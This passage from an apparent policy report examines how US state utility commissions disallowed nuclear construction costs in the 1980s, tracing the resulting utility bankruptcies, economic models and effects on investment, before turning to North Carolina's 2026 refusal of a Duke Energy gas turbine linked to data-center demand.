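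Because of New Hampshire's ban, the licensing delay also kept Seabrook out of customers' rates. In August 1987 the company asked for an emergency increase of 15 percent, or $71 million a year. This would have given it a 15.28 percent return on $464.5 million, about a quarter of the $1.77 billion it had invested in Seabrook. The commission agreed that the company probably couldn't pay its bills, but thought the ban prevented it from helping. Raising the same money from the plants already in rates would have required a 52 percent return on equity before tax.

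The company missed a bond payment in October. On January 26, 1988, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the ban was constitutional and applied even in an emergency. The company filed for bankruptcy two days later. One financial analyst said the ruling had ended a rescue plan that looked workable.

The ruling was the immediate cause, but lifting the ban might not have saved the company for long. At the same 15.28 percent, a return on the whole Seabrook investment would have cost customers $271 million a year, an increase of about 57 percent. The company had put $214 million into Seabrook by April 1979, just before the ban took effect, and spent nearly 90 percent of the eventual total afterwards. In *In re Public Service Co*, Justice Batchelder (1988) described the company as now wanting "a bailout" and noted that the commission had already raised the allowed return to compensate investors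 for the added risk.

No commission had disallowed any Seabrook costs as imprudent. The company ran out of money when it did because of the licensing delay and the ban, but the underlying problem was that it had invested far more in one reactor than it could support without a very large rate increase.

The state then negotiated a takeover by Northeast Utilities, a neighboring company, for $2.3 billion. The agreement raised base rates by an average of 5.5 percent a year for seven years from January 1990, or 45 percent in total. Consumer groups argued that the commission should first have determined how much of Seabrook's cost was prudent and useful, but the court said the legislature had not required this. Batchelder and one other justice dissented.

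The commission thought ordinary ratemaking would probably have led to even higher rates. Some of the 45 percent would have covered inflation, but customers still paid heavily for Seabrook once it started running in 1990. Years later, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly, the company had $800 million of stranded costs, meaning investments it might not recover if customers could choose their supplier.

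### El Paso Electric

El Paso Electric owned 15.8 percent of each of the three Palo Verde reactors in Arizona. It filed for bankruptcy in January 1992 after failing to win rate increases to pay for its share. The Los Angeles Times' *Texas Utility Seeks Bankruptcy Protection* (1992) reported that investments in commercial real estate and savings institutions had also hurt the company, and that it owed creditors about $500 million.

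El Paso Electric was vulnerable because of how it financed its reactors. In 1986 it sold its share of the second reactor for about $684 million and leased it back. The sale raised cash immediately, but the company then owed rent whether or not regulators let it collect enough from customers to cover it. A default on the leases could have put it in default on nearly all its other borrowing, according to the American Banker's *El Paso Electric Gains Time to Fix Palo Verde Ties, Other Troubles*. In the same period, Texas regulators made the company wait up to five years to recover about $16 million of costs on the third reactor.

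The Texas commission also refused to let the company recover its investment in the third reactor, which the commission considered excess capacity. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Palo Verde Disallowance Upheld* (1995) dates that order to 1992, so it probably came after the bankruptcy filing, though the company may have known it was coming. Regulators clearly contributed to the bankruptcy by refusing rate increases, but so did the leases and the losses on other businesses.

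El Paso Electric reorganized as an independent company after a planned merger with Central and South West, a larger utility group, fell through. In *Docket No. 12700*, Texas regulators approved a settlement that froze the company's base rates for ten years from August 1995, with limited exceptions. The freeze largely protected Texas customers from further increases to pay for the reactors.

### Cajun Electric

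Cajun Electric, a Louisiana cooperative, is the clearest example of a disallowance leading directly to bankruptcy. It sold wholesale power to the twelve local cooperatives that owned it, which served more than a million people. In 1979 it agreed to buy 30 percent of Gulf States' River Bend reactor, and a federal agency lent it $1.6 billion for the purchase.

In June 1994 the state commission found that Cajun had been imprudent to join the project and could not recover its losses through higher rates, according to the Louisiana Department of Natural Resources' *Cooperatively-Owned Electric Utilities*. The commission later ordered Cajun to cut its wholesale rates by $30.2 million a year because its River Bend investment was not used and useful. Cajun filed for bankruptcy on December 21. It owed the federal government $4.2 billion and said the lower rates made repayment impossible, according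 to the department's *1995 Highlights*.

The rate cut was small compared with the interest on that debt. At an illustrative rate of 7 percent, Cajun would have owed $294 million a year, almost ten times the cut. Cajun was probably in serious trouble already, since it had sued Gulf States in 1989 to get out of the contract and recover its investment.

Cajun had no outside shareholders to absorb the loss, so its customers or its lender had to. Kansas had exempted a cooperative from part of its Wolf Creek deductions for a similar reason. In Louisiana, much of Cajun's loss fell on its federal lender, and therefore on taxpayers. A settlement gave the lender control of Cajun's share of River Bend. In 1997 a Philadelphia utility agreed to buy that share for $50 million, about 3 percent of what Cajun had invested. The buyer backed out, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department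 Sues Utility Company for Reneging on Deal to Purchase Share* (1998).

*RUS' Electric Loan Portfolio*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that one cooperative's bankruptcy had reduced the accrued interest it owed the same lender by $1.1 billion between 1996 and 1998. The size and timing suggest that the cooperative was Cajun. NRG, which took over Cajun's other plants, offered the local cooperatives long-term contracts at what IJGlobal's *A long haul, but Cajun comes in* called a competitive cost, and seven of them signed for 25 years.

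### Companies that came close

About half a dozen of the largest electric utilities were close to insolvency in 1985, according to Burns and colleagues. Long Island Lighting had the most expensive problem, its Shoreham reactor. New York's commission disallowed $1.395 billion of the reactor's cost in 1985 because of mismanagement, and the plant still had no full operating license in 1987. In February 1989 the company and Governor Mario Cuomo agreed to transfer the plant to the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that would close and dismantle it.

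In return, the company got rate increases that let it recover most of its remaining investment. Its customers therefore paid for much of a reactor that never entered commercial service. Strictly applying the used-and-useful test would have protected them, but it would probably have bankrupted the company.

Gulf States lost more in proportion to its investment. Louisiana disallowed $1.4 billion of the $3 billion the company had put into River Bend, and Cajun was withholding part of its share of the plant's running costs. Gulf States nevertheless avoided bankruptcy and later became part of Entergy, a larger utility group. Louisiana later reviewed the company's profits and ordered it to cut yearly revenue by $12.7 million, then ordered a further cut of $33.3 million and a $9.6 million refund to customers. The company challenged the refund and most of the later cut in court (Calogero, 1999, *Entergy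 Gulf States, Inc. v. Louisiana Public Service Commission*).

In January 1984 Public Service Indiana abandoned the half-built Marble Hill nuclear plant, on which the owners had spent about $2.5 billion. A settlement with the state kept the company out of bankruptcy but left shareholders with most of the loss. In April 1985 Indiana passed a law that let the commission approve a plant's costs in stages and guarantee that the utility would recover the approved part. The Congressional Budget Office thought such reviews would make investment less risky and give utilities a chance to stop construction early if demand weakened.

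| Company | Immediate cause of distress | The commission's part | Who paid in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Service Company of New Hampshire | Finished reactor without a license, missed bond payment | Followed the state's ban on early charges and made no prudence disallowance | Investors, and customers through a 45% increase over seven years |
| El Paso Electric | Failed rate requests, reactor leases and losses on other investments | Denied rate increases and excluded one reactor as surplus | Mostly investors, with Texas base rates frozen for ten years |
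| Cajun Electric | Rate cut on top of $4.2 billion of federal debt | Found the investment imprudent and not used and useful | Largely federal taxpayers |
| Long Island Lighting | Reactor costing over $5 billion without a full license | Disallowed $1.395 billion, then approved the deal to close the plant | Customers for most of the plant, shareholders for part |
| Gulf States | Large investment in one reactor | Disallowed $1.4 billion | Shareholders for the disallowed part, customers for the rest |
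| Public Service Indiana | Canceled reactors | Approved a settlement | Mostly shareholders |

Of the three bankrupt companies, only Cajun is known to have filed as a direct result of a disallowance. But the disallowance mattered so much because Cajun had borrowed billions of dollars. Gulf States and Long Island Lighting survived much larger disallowances.

### Why commissions usually stopped short

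Burns and colleagues described a model by Alvin Kaufman and Donald Dulchinos of the Congressional Research Service, which suggested that customers would pay more if a commission refused to charge them for a failed plant and let the utility go bankrupt. The model's hypothetical utility has $3 billion of ordinary capital. It borrows another $2 billion and spends it, plus financing costs, on a plant it then abandons.

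If the commission lets customers cover that debt, the utility can refinance it at 14 percent. If it refuses, the utility goes bankrupt and investors demand higher returns on all its debt and on its equity. The first three columns of results come from the model. The last column applies the same rates to a case in which the bankruptcy court cancels the plant debt.

| | Before the loss | Customers cover the plant debt | Bankruptcy, plant debt remains | Bankruptcy, plant debt canceled |
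|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old debt, $1.3 billion | 10% | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| Plant debt, $2 billion | none | 14% | 18% | none |
| Preferred shares, $300 million | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Common equity, $1.4 billion | 14% | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| **Yearly return customers pay** | **$351 million** | **$630 million** | **$805 million** | **$444 million** |

In the model, an average household pays $235 more a year without a bankruptcy and $382 more with one. But this result depends on the assumption that customers pay interest on the abandoned plant even after the commission has refused to charge them for it. Kaufman and Dulchinos acknowledged that a court would probably reduce or restructure some of the debt. If the court canceled all the plant debt, customers would pay $186 million a year less than if the commission had rescued the company.

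The model also seems to understate what customers would pay if shareholders earned nothing. Burns and colleagues reported that rates would then hardly rise, but removing the shareholders' return from the bankruptcy case still leaves customers paying $567 million, $216 million more than before the loss. That is less than they would pay under the rescue, so bankruptcy could be cheaper for customers if shareholders were wiped out.

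Under the 1978 bankruptcy law, a reorganization plan that changed a utility's rates needed the state commission's approval or had to be conditional on it. But if the commission refused, the court might liquidate the company. It was also unclear whether the commission had a right to take part in the case before the court was ready to confirm a plan. Burns and colleagues thought commissions already had most of a bankruptcy court's powers, but not the power to cancel debts.

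If a commission forced one utility into insolvency, others in the state might have to pay more to borrow, because lenders would worry that the commission would let them fail too. Electricity service would probably continue, since a bankrupt company could keep running its plants. Burns and colleagues concluded that forcing a utility into insolvency might benefit customers only if the utility had made a large investment that would not be useful in the near future.

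The Congressional Budget Office estimated that letting the most distressed utilities recover all their construction costs at once would raise first-year prices by 15 to 70 percent. It expected most commissions to divide the costs in a way that avoided bankruptcy but left the companies financially weak for longer. Long Island Lighting was in roughly that position after its 1985 disallowance.

A commission could also lose control over rates. Burns and colleagues warned that a bankrupt utility might put its power plants in a separate wholesale company, which the federal government would regulate. The state might then have to pass the federally approved price on to customers, as Mississippi later had to do for Grand Gulf. Within a year of filing for bankruptcy, Public Service Company of New Hampshire tried to move from state to federal regulation. Its plan would have raised rates by 30 to 40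 percent over three to five years, whether or not Seabrook ever ran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Hampshire Utility Attempts to Reorganize*. State officials opposed the plan, and their later agreement with Northeast Utilities kept retail rates under the state commission.

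## Judging whether disallowances stopped new reactors

American utilities stopped ordering reactors years before state commissions began disallowing large construction costs. They ordered 28 reactors in 1974 but only 4 in 1975. The last two orders came in 1978, and no utility placed another until the 2000s. The Energy Information Administration counted orders and cancellations through 1982. Commissions disallowed nearly all of the money in the mid-1980s or later. New York ruled on Shoreham, Kansas on Wolf Creek and Missouri on Callaway in 1985.

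| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors canceled | Orders remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 | 131 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 162 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | 203 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | 224 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 215 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 217 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 211 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | 199 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | 191 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | 175 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | 169 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 151 |

The fall in orders also came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Utilities placed few orders after 1974 and later canceled all of them, according to *Nuclear Transition* (Tomain and Burton, 1987).

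Disallowances could still have led some owners to abandon reactors already under construction. Utilities may also have expected them, since prudence cases became more common after 1974 and New York began investigating Shoreham in 1979. After 1985, the fear of similar losses could have kept utilities from ordering more reactors.

### Why utilities canceled reactors

The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for all 100 cancellations. It took them from the commission's ruling if there was one and the cancellation had cost more than $50 million. Otherwise it asked the utility. Many cancellations had more than one reason, so the counts for each reason add up to more than 100.

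| Reason given | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing safety rules and licensing delays | 38 |
| Another source of power became cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused permission | 6 |

Fear of a disallowance was not among the main reasons executives gave for not building new reactors. But they had a motive to blame outside events, because regulators could have refused to let them recover their spending if they admitted to poor management. The agency therefore checked each reason against data for the whole industry.

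Until 1972, regional planners expected peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year or more, but by 1982 they expected between 1.8 and 4.2 percent. The agency thought slower expected growth could justify canceling a reactor if it delayed the need for the plant long enough. Slower growth did not always justify canceling, because some reactors would have saved money by replacing expensive oil and gas generation even if demand hardly grew. The agency did not think new safety rules were enough to justify canceling a reactor by themselves, but the rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

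Commissions were partly responsible for utilities' difficulty in raising money. In the early 1960s, utilities got about 30 percent of their capital from outside investors, but by the early 1980s they needed over half from them. Investors' willingness to supply it depended on the rates commissions allowed. Joskow (1989), an economist of electricity regulation, found that utilities earned less than their allowed return on shareholders' money for most of the period from 1974 to 1985. A rate case took at least a year and often relied on old costs, so rates lagged behind inflation. By raising rates slowly, commissions probably contributed to some cancellations well before they disallowed large construction costs.

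States stopped six reactors directly by refusing permission to build them. New York's siting board, for example, preferred a coal plant to two reactors that Long Island Lighting wanted to build at Jamesport. In such cases the state acted before the utility had spent most of the money, so there was little to disallow.

Falling demand could evidently stop a reactor without any threat from a commission. Publicly owned utilities had no shareholders whom a state commission could force to bear a loss, yet they canceled reactors too. Six of their units accounted for $4.2 billion of the roughly $10 billion that utilities lost on cancellations. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, canceled four reactors in 1982 although it had no trouble raising capital. The Energy Information Administration said that lower demand forecasts had delayed the need for at least four of the TVA's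 units so long that finishing them no longer made economic sense.

Demand explains only part of the cancellations, because from 1972 to 1982 utilities canceled about 110,000 megawatts of reactors but only 23,000 megawatts of coal, oil and gas plants. Reactors took longer to build and cost more, so a utility short of money had more to gain by canceling one.

### How a commission's rules affect a half-built plant

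Refusing to let customers pay for a failed plant does not always encourage a utility to cancel it. Burns and colleagues imagined a reactor on which a company had spent $600 million and needed another $400 million to finish. The company should ignore the $600 million, which it cannot get back, and finish the reactor only if the electricity will be worth at least $400 million more than it costs to produce.

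Suppose lower demand has reduced that value to $300 million. If the commission lets the company recover its prudent spending either way, the company has no financial reason to finish the reactor, and the commission can tell it to stop. If the commission pays only for plants that operate, the company will finish the reactor because canceling it would lose $600 million. If the commission pays only for plants that operate and are needed, the company will cancel the reactor because finishing it would add to the loss.

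Disallowances may therefore have caused some cancellations and prevented others. Many of the reactors that utilities later abandoned were already in trouble before the large disallowances began. In April 1983 the Energy Information Administration listed 13 unfinished reactors as especially likely to be canceled, mainly because utilities had built so little of them and the industry had financial problems. One was the second unit at Marble Hill in Indiana, which its owner abandoned in January 1984, over a year before the Shoreham ruling. Another was the second Vogtle reactor, which Georgia Power finished.

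### The case that disallowances discouraged new orders

Disallowances are a more plausible explanation for the lack of orders after 1985. Reactors took so long to build that utilities had to order them years before they needed the power. In *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1984) advised Congress that if reactors were to supply a major part of any new capacity needed in the 1990s and beyond, utilities would have to order them before 1990. Commissions issued many of their largest disallowances in those years.

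In *Prudence issues affecting the US electric utility industry*, a 1987 report for the federal government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the engineering company United Engineers and Constructors wrote that disallowances had discouraged orders for large nuclear and coal plants and had "contributed" to the absence of reactor orders since 1978. The company built power plants, so it had an interest in seeing orders resume. Its claim also settles little, because "contributed" could mean a large effect or a small one, and most of the disallowances came too late to affect orders in the first half of that period.

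Joskow explained how disallowances might have discouraged new plants. Utilities had learned that a commission might not let them recover the cost of a large plant even if it was fully justified. Shareholders had absorbed roughly 20 percent of their nuclear investment, and he knew of no commission that had rewarded a utility for a plant worth more than it cost. Utilities therefore expected the return on a new plant to be lower than the cost of financing it. Few were willing to build large plants, even where they needed more capacity. Utilities were instead choosing smaller units, buying power from other companies or helping customers use less.

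Some commissions stated the risk explicitly. Massachusetts regulators warned in 1984 that utilities would recover the cost of plants they started later only if those plants proved used and useful (Kalt, Lee and Leonard, 1987, *Re-Establishing the Regulatory Bargain in the Electric Utility Industry*). A company considering a reactor there would have had to predict demand more than ten years ahead and bear the cost if it was wrong.

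Tomain and Burton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events. They thought regulators had been too generous, and that making customers share the losses had shielded the nuclear industry from the full cost of its mistakes and encouraged utilities to invest too much. They did not expect utilities to build more reactors until costs fell and the public accepted the industry's claims about safety. Their account fits the common practice of letting utilities recover the prudent cost of canceled reactors over about ten years, while Joskow's fits the way regulators treated expensive finished ones. A utility deciding whether to order a reactor in 1987 had seen both, but the treatment of finished reactors was more recent and more frightening.

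### The shortage that did not come

If disallowances had stopped utilities from building plants that customers needed, the country should eventually have run short of power. Richard Pierce, a law professor, predicted in 1991 that shortages would occur during the 1990s. He blamed the state commissions in part, but Rossi's reply, *Redeeming Judicial Review* (1994), notes that he also thought the courts had paralyzed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission by reviewing its decisions too closely.

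The national shortage did not come, and the country still had surplus capacity in the early 1990s. New gas-fired plants could produce electricity more cheaply than many existing plants, and in 1992 Congress made it easier for independent companies to build plants. Two years later, Pierce (1994) predicted in *The State of the Transition to Competitive Markets in Natural Gas* how the electricity industry would become competitive. In states with high electricity prices, people complained that regulated power cost too much, and White (1996) found that customers and new producers there had strong reasons to press regulators to allow competition.

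Pierce was mistaken, but disallowances may still have led utilities not to build reactors, and customers may have been better off as a result. A reactor ordered in 1986 would probably have opened in the late 1990s, when it would have had to compete with cheap gas. The absence of a shortage is evidence that not building reactors did little harm, but it is weaker evidence that utilities would have left them unbuilt without disallowances.

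### How hindsight can improve or distort investment

A utility that recovers all its costs has little reason to avoid a risky project. Suppose a reactor is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $2 billion, and a coal plant that would do the same job costs $1.3 billion. The reactor costs $1.5 billion on average, so the coal plant is the better choice. But if the commission lets the utility recover either cost and allows a slightly generous return, the utility earns more by building the reactor.

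Now suppose the commission lets the utility charge customers no more than the $1.3 billion that the coal plant would have cost. If the reactor goes badly, the utility loses $700 million. Its expected loss is $350 million, so it builds the coal plant instead. Lyon (1991), in *Regulation with 20-20 Hindsight*, reached a similar result in a formal model. When regulators based their review on the costs a utility could have avoided, the utility became less inclined to build oversized, risky projects and invested closer to the cost-minimizing amount.

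The same rule can prevent a good project. If the reactor is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $1.4 billion, it costs $1.2 billion on average, which is $100 million less than coal. But the utility still loses $100 million if the reactor costs $1.4 billion and gains nothing if it costs $1 billion. It therefore expects to lose $50 million and builds the coal plant. The commission can correct this by allowing a return that is worth an extra $50 million on average. Customers would then pay an average of $1.2 billion for the reactor, still $100 million less than for coal. Lyon likewise found that a commission might have to raise the allowed return to keep a utility from expecting a loss.

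Investors also have to believe that the commission will keep allowing the higher return after they have built the plant. *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1994) models regulation as a repeated game between a utility and a regulator, in which demand varies unpredictably. The regulator gains immediately by underpaying for existing plants, but the utility may respond by refusing to build more.

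Suppose underpaying the utility would save customers $500 million now, but lost investment would later cost them $60 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that cost is worth $600 million today, so the regulator does better by paying in full. At 15 percent it is worth only $400 million, and a regulator concerned only with customers' costs would underpay. Slow demand growth also makes underpaying more tempting, because customers lose less if the utility stops building. This could describe the mid-1980s, when many states had more capacity than they needed. Joskow thought the surplus had given regulators an opportunity to take advantage of investors before any shortage made the cost apparent.

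Gilbert and Newbery found that a binding commitment to pay a fair return on prudently invested capital made efficient investment possible in a wider range of conditions, because it limits what the regulator can gain from breaking its word. In *Duquesne*, the US Supreme Court declined to make such a rule a constitutional requirement, so American utilities had to rely mostly on state law and their commissions' reputations.

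### How many plants a cautious utility would build

Burns and colleagues calculated how a strict rule could affect a utility's plans. Their imaginary company, Consolidated Power, is deciding in 1986 how many 400-megawatt units to build for 1996. Each unit will cost $1 billion by the time it opens. The company's best forecast is that customers will need four units, with a 31 percent chance that they will need three or fewer and the same chance that they will need five or more.

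The commission agrees at the start that building four units is prudent, but when the units open, it lets the company charge customers only for the units they need. If the company builds four and customers need three, the company loses $1 billion. If customers need four or more, the company earns only its cost of capital, with no extra profit to offset the possible loss.

The middle columns of the table come from Burns and colleagues. The last column extends their example to show how far the allowed return would have to exceed the company's cost of capital for each unit to be worth adding. It assumes equal yearly depreciation over 30 years and a 10 percent cost of capital.

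| Units built | Company's expected loss | Chance that customers need more | Extra return needed to add the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 99.98% | none |
| 1 | $0.2 million | 99.4% | almost none |
| 2 | $6.4 million | 93.3% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 3 | $73.2 million | 69.2% | 1.0 percentage points |
| 4 | $381.7 million | 30.9% | 6.5 percentage points |

With no extra return, the company does best by building nothing, even though Burns and colleagues thought it might halve its expected loss on four units, to $191 million, by starting them at different times and canceling some before completion. The company might build something quickly once a shortage appeared, but plants that can be built quickly usually produce more expensive power.

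The result is less extreme in the last column, where a company whose allowed return is slightly more than one percentage point too high would build three of the four units. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that allowed returns were generous over four decades, so strict review would probably make a utility build too little but not stop building altogether.

The effect could be greater on a large reactor than on small units. A company that builds small units can add the ones customers will almost certainly need and decide on the rest later. If it orders a single reactor with the same total capacity, it has to commit at the start to capacity that customers might not need. Even a rule that applies equally to every technology can therefore push utilities away from reactors.

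A commission could also penalize a utility for building too little, which would give the utility a reason to build all four units. But investors would then lose money whether the forecast was too high or too low. In the example, customers' yearly capital charges for four units would rise from $424 million to $651 million to compensate investors for those losses and for an increase in the cost of capital from 10 to 12 percent. Strict review would save customers money only if it made the utility efficient enough to offset that increase in charges.

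### What utilities did after a disallowance

Lyon and Mayo tested how utilities responded to disallowances, using data on 132 utilities from 1970 to 1991. They compared investment by a utility that suffered a disallowance with investment by other utilities under the same commission. This comparison let them distinguish among three explanations for the commissions' behavior.

If commissions were taking advantage of investors in general, every utility in the state should have reduced its investment for fear of being next. If they were taking advantage only of nuclear investors, other companies building reactors should have cut back, while companies without reactors carried on. If they were punishing bad management, only the company that lost the money should have responded, because well-run utilities had little to fear.

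A utility that suffered a disallowance cut its investment by about $48 million a year. Other utilities in the state showed no significant change overall, though those building reactors to operate themselves did cut back in some of the statistical models. Lyon and Mayo found little evidence of opportunism and concluded that regulators had mostly wanted to punish particular poorly managed companies.

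This is the best direct evidence on how disallowances affected investment, and it counts against the idea that they discouraged investment across a state's whole industry. The exception for companies building reactors is important because those companies had the most reason to expect disallowances themselves. But the exception appeared only in some models, so it is weak evidence that commissions singled out nuclear power.

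The $48 million reduction is small compared with the cost of a reactor. A company that spends $3 billion on one over ten years averages $300 million a year, about six times as much. The penalty also may not have caused all of the reduction, because commissions often announced disallowances as a large plant was being finished, when the company's construction spending would have fallen anyway. How much this matters depends on how well the study's controls separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of finishing the plant.

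The study also measured total investment, which includes power lines, substations and repairs as well as new plants. If a utility gave up on reactors and spent the same amount on other equipment, its total investment would not change. Reactor orders would have been a poor measure too, because they had fallen to zero by 1979 and a disallowance in 1985 could not have reduced them further.

Studies of this kind can also miss fear that spread across state lines. They usually include controls for each year, which remove changes that affect all utilities at once, such as a recession. If the Shoreham ruling had led every utility in the country to invest $20 million less in 1986, the controls would remove that reduction too, and the study would not attribute any of it to the disallowance. Such a study could therefore be right that commissions were not opportunistic and still miss a national loss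 of confidence in reactors.

Research on how regulation affects investment has since had to deal with a different industry. Guthrie (2005) pointed out in the survey *Regulating Infrastructure* that companies regulators had once protected from new competitors now faced both competition and newer forms of price control. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's estimate of how utilities respond to a higher allowed return gives some idea of how much the fear of disallowances might reduce investment. If that fear lowered the expected return on shareholders' money by one percentage point, and utilities responded as strongly to a lower return as to a higher one, they would hold 3 to 4 percent less capital. That would be a modest reduction for a whole company, but the average could conceal a decision to avoid reactors entirely.

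### What else kept utilities from ordering

Slower growth in demand is the strongest rival explanation. According to Joskow, electricity use grew by 7.3 percent a year from 1960 to 1973 and by 2.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1985. At the slower rate, electricity use doubles in 28 years. Utilities were also still building many plants they had ordered when they expected faster growth, so they could meet demand for years without ordering more.

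Reactors had also become much more expensive. Those that opened between 1968 and 1971 cost an average of $161 per kilowatt of capacity. The average rose to $1,373 for those that opened between 1979 and 1984, and the estimate for 1987 was $3,776. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but the increase was still large enough to discourage even a company that expected to recover all its costs, because higher rates would drive away some of its customers.

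High interest rates made matters worse in the early 1980s. In 1981 utilities paid an average of 16.3 percent on new debt. The reactor in the earlier example, which takes ten years and $1 billion to build, would cost $1.59 billion by the time it entered service with financing at 10 percent, but $2.13 billion at 16 percent. By 1986 the rate on new debt had fallen to 9.6 percent, and utility shares, which had traded at 39 percent below book value in 1977, were trading at 23 percent above it. Utilities could raise money again, but they still did not order reactors. The shortage of capital that contributed to 44 of the earlier cancellations therefore cannot explain the lack of orders in the late 1980s.

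Disallowances may partly explain the lack of new reactors, but utilities also had another source of power. A 1978 federal law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, required them to buy electricity from certain independent producers, including factories that generated electricity along with heat and small plants that burned waste or used renewable energy. The price could be as high as what the utility would have spent to get the power another way. Between 1979 and 1986, companies other than utilities added about 14,700 megawatts of capacity, roughly as much as thirteen large reactors. Joskow reported forecasts that such producers would meet a third to a half of the need for new capacity over the next five to ten years, not counting reactors still under construction or awaiting licenses.

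These independent producers were partly an alternative to utility investment and partly a result of utilities' fear of disallowances. A utility could usually pass the cost of purchased power on to customers while the producer took the risk of building the plant, so disallowances made buying power more attractive. If a utility bought power from a new gas plant because it was afraid to build a reactor, both the independent producer and the fear of disallowances helped prevent a reactor order.

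When utilities ordered reactors again, only V.C. Summer in South Carolina and Vogtle in Georgia reached construction. Both states let utilities charge customers for financing costs before the reactors ran, and South Carolina also promised not to reopen approved costs. Utilities clearly valued that protection, but easier cost recovery was only one of the things that had changed since 1978. Natural gas had also become expensive in the 2000s, and the federal government was offering loan guarantees and tax credits for new reactors.

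## Using cost recovery to slow other expensive technologies

When state commissions refused to let a reactor's owner charge customers for it in the 1980s, the owner was hurt because it had no other way to recover the cost. A state that wants to slow another technology this way needs similar conditions: customers who cannot switch suppliers, a single regulator that sets rates, large costs already sunk when the regulator rules on them, and no other buyer willing to pay.

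| | Utility reactor in the 1980s | Plant selling into a competitive market | Utility gas plant today | AI company's data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the customers captive? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Does one commission set the price? | Usually | No | Usually | No |
| Does a commission judge large sunk costs? | Yes | No | Yes, but smaller ones | No |
| Would another buyer pay the full cost? | Rarely | Sometimes | Perhaps a data center | Yes, if AI sells well |

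A commission has little power over a plant that sells into a competitive market. Suppose an independent company spends $3 billion on a reactor whose electricity turns out to be worth $2 billion. The company loses $1 billion even if its managers were prudent, without any commission order. If the electricity is worth $4 billion, the company keeps the extra $1 billion, which a regulated utility normally could not. Investors who think that risk is worth taking can build without asking a commission to cover their costs.

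A rich buyer can also support a plant that the market would not. According to Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*, Microsoft has signed a long-term contract for electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which is restarting under a new name. Amazon has arranged to put a data center next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Both companies are spending their own money, so no commission has to decide whether households should pay.

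### North Carolina refuses a gas turbine

A gas plant built by a monopoly utility is the closest parallel to the old reactors. On September 18, 2026, the North Carolina Utilities Commission voted three to one against letting Duke Energy build a $584 million, 255-megawatt gas turbine in Richmond County. It would have been a "peaker", a plant that runs mainly on the hottest days and coldest nights, when demand is highest.

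The commission called the cost "staggering" and worried most about whether the demand Duke forecast would appear, according to WSOC TV's *Regulators deny $584M gas turbine project from Duke Energy* (2026). The site is across the street from a planned Amazon data center campus. Wagner (2026) reported in *In rare step, NC Utilities Commission denies Duke Energy permission* that commissioners wanted better answers about how much of the turbine's power data centers would use and who would pay for it. One commissioner, Donald van der Vaart, also wanted Duke to show that batteries could not do the same job as quickly for less money.

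The vote has no simple political explanation. The three commissioners who voted no were Republican appointees, and the one who voted yes was a Democrat, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Duke's $584M NC Gas Peaker Denied Over Data Center Cost Worries* (2026). The trade publication added that none of them objected to gas itself.

The price is about $2,290 per kilowatt. With a 10 percent return and 40 years of depreciation, customers would have paid $73 million in the first year, excluding fuel. If the turbine ran for 500 hours a year, that would be 57 cents per kilowatt-hour. That figure overstates how poor the value was, because a peaker is mainly useful for being available in an emergency, but it shows why van der Vaart asked about batteries.

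The commission had earlier approved only one of the two 800-megawatt coal units Duke applied to build at Cliffside because Duke had not proved that customers needed both, according to ELAW's *In the Matter of Application of Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC (Cliffside)*. The commission also required Duke to retire older coal plants and spend part of its revenue on energy efficiency.

### Refusing a plant before or after construction

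When a commission refuses a plant before construction, the money is never spent. A disallowance comes after the spending and only settles who bears the loss. If the commission had let Duke build the turbine and then found it unnecessary, someone would have had to bear the $584 million. Duke would have argued that the commission had already agreed the plant was needed. A large enough loss could also have led to a claim of confiscation or raised Duke's borrowing costs. After an early refusal, the company loses little more than its planning expenses.

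The disadvantage is that the commission has to act on a forecast. Suppose the turbine would be worthless if the demand never came. If the demand did come and Duke had not built the turbine, customers would pay an extra $120 million for power from elsewhere until Duke added enough capacity. Approving the turbine would then make sense only if customers were more than 83 percent likely to need it. If a shortage would cost customers as much as the turbine itself, for example because of blackouts, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. Commissions in the 1980s did not have to rely on a forecast, because they ruled after the demand had failed to appear.

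Forecasts of data center demand are especially uncertain because one customer can account for so much of it. Demand may also be more flexible than the utility assumes. SACE, a group that campaigns for clean energy, reports in *NC Public Staff Finds Duke Is Jumping the Gun on Gas Buildout* that North Carolina's Public Staff, which represents consumers, modeled a program to manage large customers' power use. Duke includes such a program in its agreements with prospective large customers but had left it out of its own model. The staff found that the program would delay gas plants and save customers more than $1 billion over ten years.

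The refusal stopped only one gas turbine. In October 2025 the same commission had approved Duke's second new gas plant at Hyco Lake over objections from local people and customers, according to the Sierra Club's *N.C. Regulators Approve Duke’s Second New Gas Plant on Hyco Lake* (2025). Duke has also applied to build an 850-megawatt gas turbine plant in Rowan County. Two months after the refusal, the commission extended Duke's authority to prepare for new reactors. Because the refusal was based on need and cost, Duke can also apply again with better evidence on those points.

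### What a commission can reach in AI

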